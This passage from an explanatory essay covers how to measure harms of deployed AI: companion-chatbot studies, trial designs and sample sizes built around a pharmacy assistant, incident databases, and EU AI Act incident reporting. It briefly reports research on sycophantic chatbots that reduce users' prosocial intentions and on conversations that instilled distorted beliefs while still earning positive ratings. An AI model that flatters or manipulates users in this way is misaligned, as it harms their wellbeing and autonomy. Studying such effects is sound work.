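The two chatbots had the same instructions on tone and format, so the sycophancy itself is the likely cause. The researchers had announced the satisfaction measure in advance, but only as exploratory, so the result is worth replicating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had earlier found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict. That study measured what people said they would do, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured something closer to effects on users' lives by asking about their relationships over several weeks. Both studies relied on participants' own reports.

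Smaller or longer studies of companion chatbots are less conclusive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness. With 183 people split into two groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the effect in the deactivation trial. The lack of a clear effect therefore doesn't contradict the deactivation trial's result.

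*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year, far longer than any of the trials. It links sustained companionship use to lower well-being. But it had no randomised groups, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned. Its statistical correction for dropout works only if the model of who returned is roughly right. People who stopped answering because their lives had improved can look the same in the first survey as people who stopped because their lives had become much worse.

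### Testing for harm in a live system

The pharmacy can run its own trial by changing a feature for only some customers. Suppose it wants to know whether a new reminder, "Ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen for more than a few days", prevents kidney injuries. It shows the reminder to a random half of customers whenever they ask about painkillers, then compares everyone in that half with everyone in the other, including those who never asked. If it compared only the customers who saw the reminder with all the rest, it would be comparing people in pain with people who mostly were not.

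The pharmacy should randomise by customer rather than by message, because otherwise the same person could get the reminder on Monday but not on Tuesday. If families share an account, it should randomise by household.

Companies rarely launch everywhere on one day, so one that can't easily run two versions side by side can use a staggered rollout to compare places that have the system with places still waiting for it. For example, a pharmacy chain could introduce the assistant in four randomly chosen branches each month until all 40 have it. Suppose emergency visits for medication problems rise from 10 to 13 per 10,000 customers in the early branches, and from 9 to 11 in the waiting branches over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 3 − 2, or one extra visit per 10,000 customers.

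This calculation assumes that visits in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Introducing the assistant to branches in random order makes that plausible. If the chain instead starts with its busiest city branches, a winter flu outbreak in the cities could look like an effect of the assistant.

Both designs require data on what happened to the customers, and the pharmacy has no record of hospital visits. It has to link its own records to health records, for example through a trusted organisation that matches the two and returns the results without names. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, hope that monitoring will eventually extend to health outcomes, but warn that data held separately by different organisations may prevent this. Links can also fail for particular groups, such as people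 who move house or change their names, and the pharmacy might then wrongly count them as uninjured.

#### Ethical and privacy limits

A trial is defensible when informed people disagree about which version is safer and both versions include every safeguard already known to work. No one may give customers advice known to be dangerous in order to count the injuries. Testing the reminder would be defensible if pharmacists suspected that customers ignored such messages or that frequent warnings made them stop reading. An independent group should be able to end the trial early if one version is clearly worse.

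Companies routinely test colours and layouts on users without asking, but Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. The same argument applies at least as strongly to experiments involving kidney damage. Requiring consent can make the sample less representative, because the people who agree may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse. Randomising among those who agree still gives a fair comparison within that group.

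Linked data is more sensitive than either source alone. A chat log may mention chest pain and a hospital record may contain a diagnosis, and together they can identify someone even without a name. The organisation that links them should release only group totals, withhold very small counts and delete the link when the study ends, but if it deletes the link too soon, nobody can check a disputed result.

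### How many people it takes

The trials described above are far too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, there is only a 6% chance that any of 625 participants will experience it. The trials can detect small average changes in loneliness, but they provide almost no evidence about rare outcomes such as suicide.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

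n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the system has no effect, there is a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

To detect a rise from 1 to 2 harms per 10,000 people, the pharmacy needs about 235,000 people in each group. The whole result would then rest on about 24 injuries in one group and 47 in the other. Small changes in the situation alter the number enormously:

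| Situation | Harms per 10,000 in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Harm doubles | 1 and 2 | 235,000 |
| Health records miss half the injuries | 0.5 and 1 | 470,000 |
| Only half of the second group uses the feature | 1 and 1.5 | 780,000 |
| Harm rises by a tenth | 1 and 1.1 | 16 million |
| Harm doubles among high-risk customers | 100 and 200 | 2,300 |

The last row suggests that if most kidney injuries occur in older customers who take several medicines, a trial of those customers alone could be 100 times smaller. Its result would not apply to everyone else, but it would cover the people most likely to be hurt.

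The trial can also be smaller if it measures an earlier step in the chain from advice to injury. If the assistant's advice raises daily ibuprofen use from 10% to 30% among customers who ask, about 60 people in each group are enough to detect the increase. That would establish that customers act on bad advice. The pharmacy could combine this result with medical research on ibuprofen to estimate the number of injuries, but the estimate would depend on how closely its customers resemble the patients in that research.

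A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the system is safe. If the pharmacy tested 20,000 people in each group and found two injuries in each, the true injury rates could still differ several-fold. The pharmacy should report the largest increase in harm that the data can't rule out.

### Incident databases and complaints

Complaints can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. If three customers report that the assistant told them to take a weekly arthritis drug every day, the pharmacy doesn't need data from 235,000 people to justify correcting the assistant immediately. It can check the three traces, search for similar answers and warn everyone who received one. Public collections of incident reports can reveal such dangers across companies. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports and public submissions, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly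 wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents.

These sources are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because only some injuries are reported. Suppose the assistant injures 200 people in its first year and 2% of them complain. The next year it injures 100, but 10% complain after a television programme about AI and medicines. Complaints rise from 4 to 10 while injuries fall by half. A database of news stories also over-represents famous companies, unusual events and countries whose press its editors can read. It doesn't record how many people used the system without being hurt, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

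Some harmed users will never complain because they don't know they have been harmed. In Anthropic's study, most users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. An operator who treated satisfaction as a sign of safety would have wrongly judged these conversations to be safer than average.

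Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues conclude that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor AI in health. The pharmacy can make the complaints it receives more useful by asking every customer who complains the same questions: what they did after reading the answer, what happened to them and whether they have seen a doctor. It should also preserve the trace as soon as a complaint arrives, so that it isn't deleted after the usual 90 days.

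### The causal link that EU law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. This standard of proof is much lower than a trial's, which matters because a company that waited for a trial before reporting an injury might never report it. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

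The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition can therefore cover a case in which the pharmacy's assistant orders 20 mg, another agent accepts the order, and a customer takes the tablets, faints and fractures her skull. The steps in between do not by themselves break the legal link.

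A report under Article 73 means that the system may well have contributed to the damage. Counting these reports as proven harms would overstate the number of harms, though an unreported case may still have been harmful. After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A pharmacy that deploys someone else's system must tell the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident.

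The duty covers only high-risk systems, so postponing the high-risk rules also delays its practical effect. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the device regulations' own rules also require reports of injuries when a causal link is reasonably possible. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, whether or not the product built on the model is high-risk.

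All of these rules start from an identifiable incident. A small increase in a common illness produces none.

### Harms that no single case reveals

Suppose ten million people use a pharmacy assistant whose warnings about drowsiness are slightly too weak, which raises their yearly risk of a serious fall from 1 to 2 in 10,000. They would have 2,000 serious falls a year, 1,000 more than without the assistant. The extra falls would look like the others, so even a perfect investigation of one fall could conclude only that there was a 50% chance that the assistant caused it. The harm can be detected only by comparing the overall fall rate among users with the rate in a similar group who don't use the assistant.

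A small shift in an average can also have large effects at the extremes. If an AI system raised everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the typical user would hardly notice. But if loneliness follows a bell curve, the share of users more than two standard deviations above the original average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more very lonely people per million users. This calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is unlikely, so researchers should check directly what happens to the users who were loneliest at the start.

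Other harms build up over time in one person's life. Asking a chatbot to write one difficult message to a partner is usually harmless, but Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances can compound, leaving people in situations shaped by choices that were not fully their own. A monitor that grades conversations one at a time would pass every message. Studying this harm would require following the same people for years, and the Character.AI study shows how many of them may drop out.

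Operators may not look for such effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get attention and how an organisation measures success or failure. If the pharmacy's plan lists only poisonings and allergic reactions, nobody will check whether customers have stopped talking to pharmacists. Before launch, the pharmacy should choose a few outcomes that develop slowly, such as how often customers consult a pharmacist and how many have an untreated condition, and measure them while some people still don't have the assistant.

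Even a good trial can miss an effect that depends on everyone using the system. In the deactivation experiment, the participants' friends and colleagues could still use AI. A person who gives it up alone may find that others are busy with their own assistants, but if a whole town gave it up, people might become more sociable. The effect on the town could then be larger than the trial measured. It could also be smaller, if participants mainly spent more time with friends who would otherwise have seen someone else.

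To measure effects on that scale, researchers have to compare whole towns or regions. Randomising 20 towns gives only 20 units to compare, however many people live in them, so a local factory closure can obscure the assistant's effect. Once every town has the assistant, researchers can only compare the present with the past, when much else was different.
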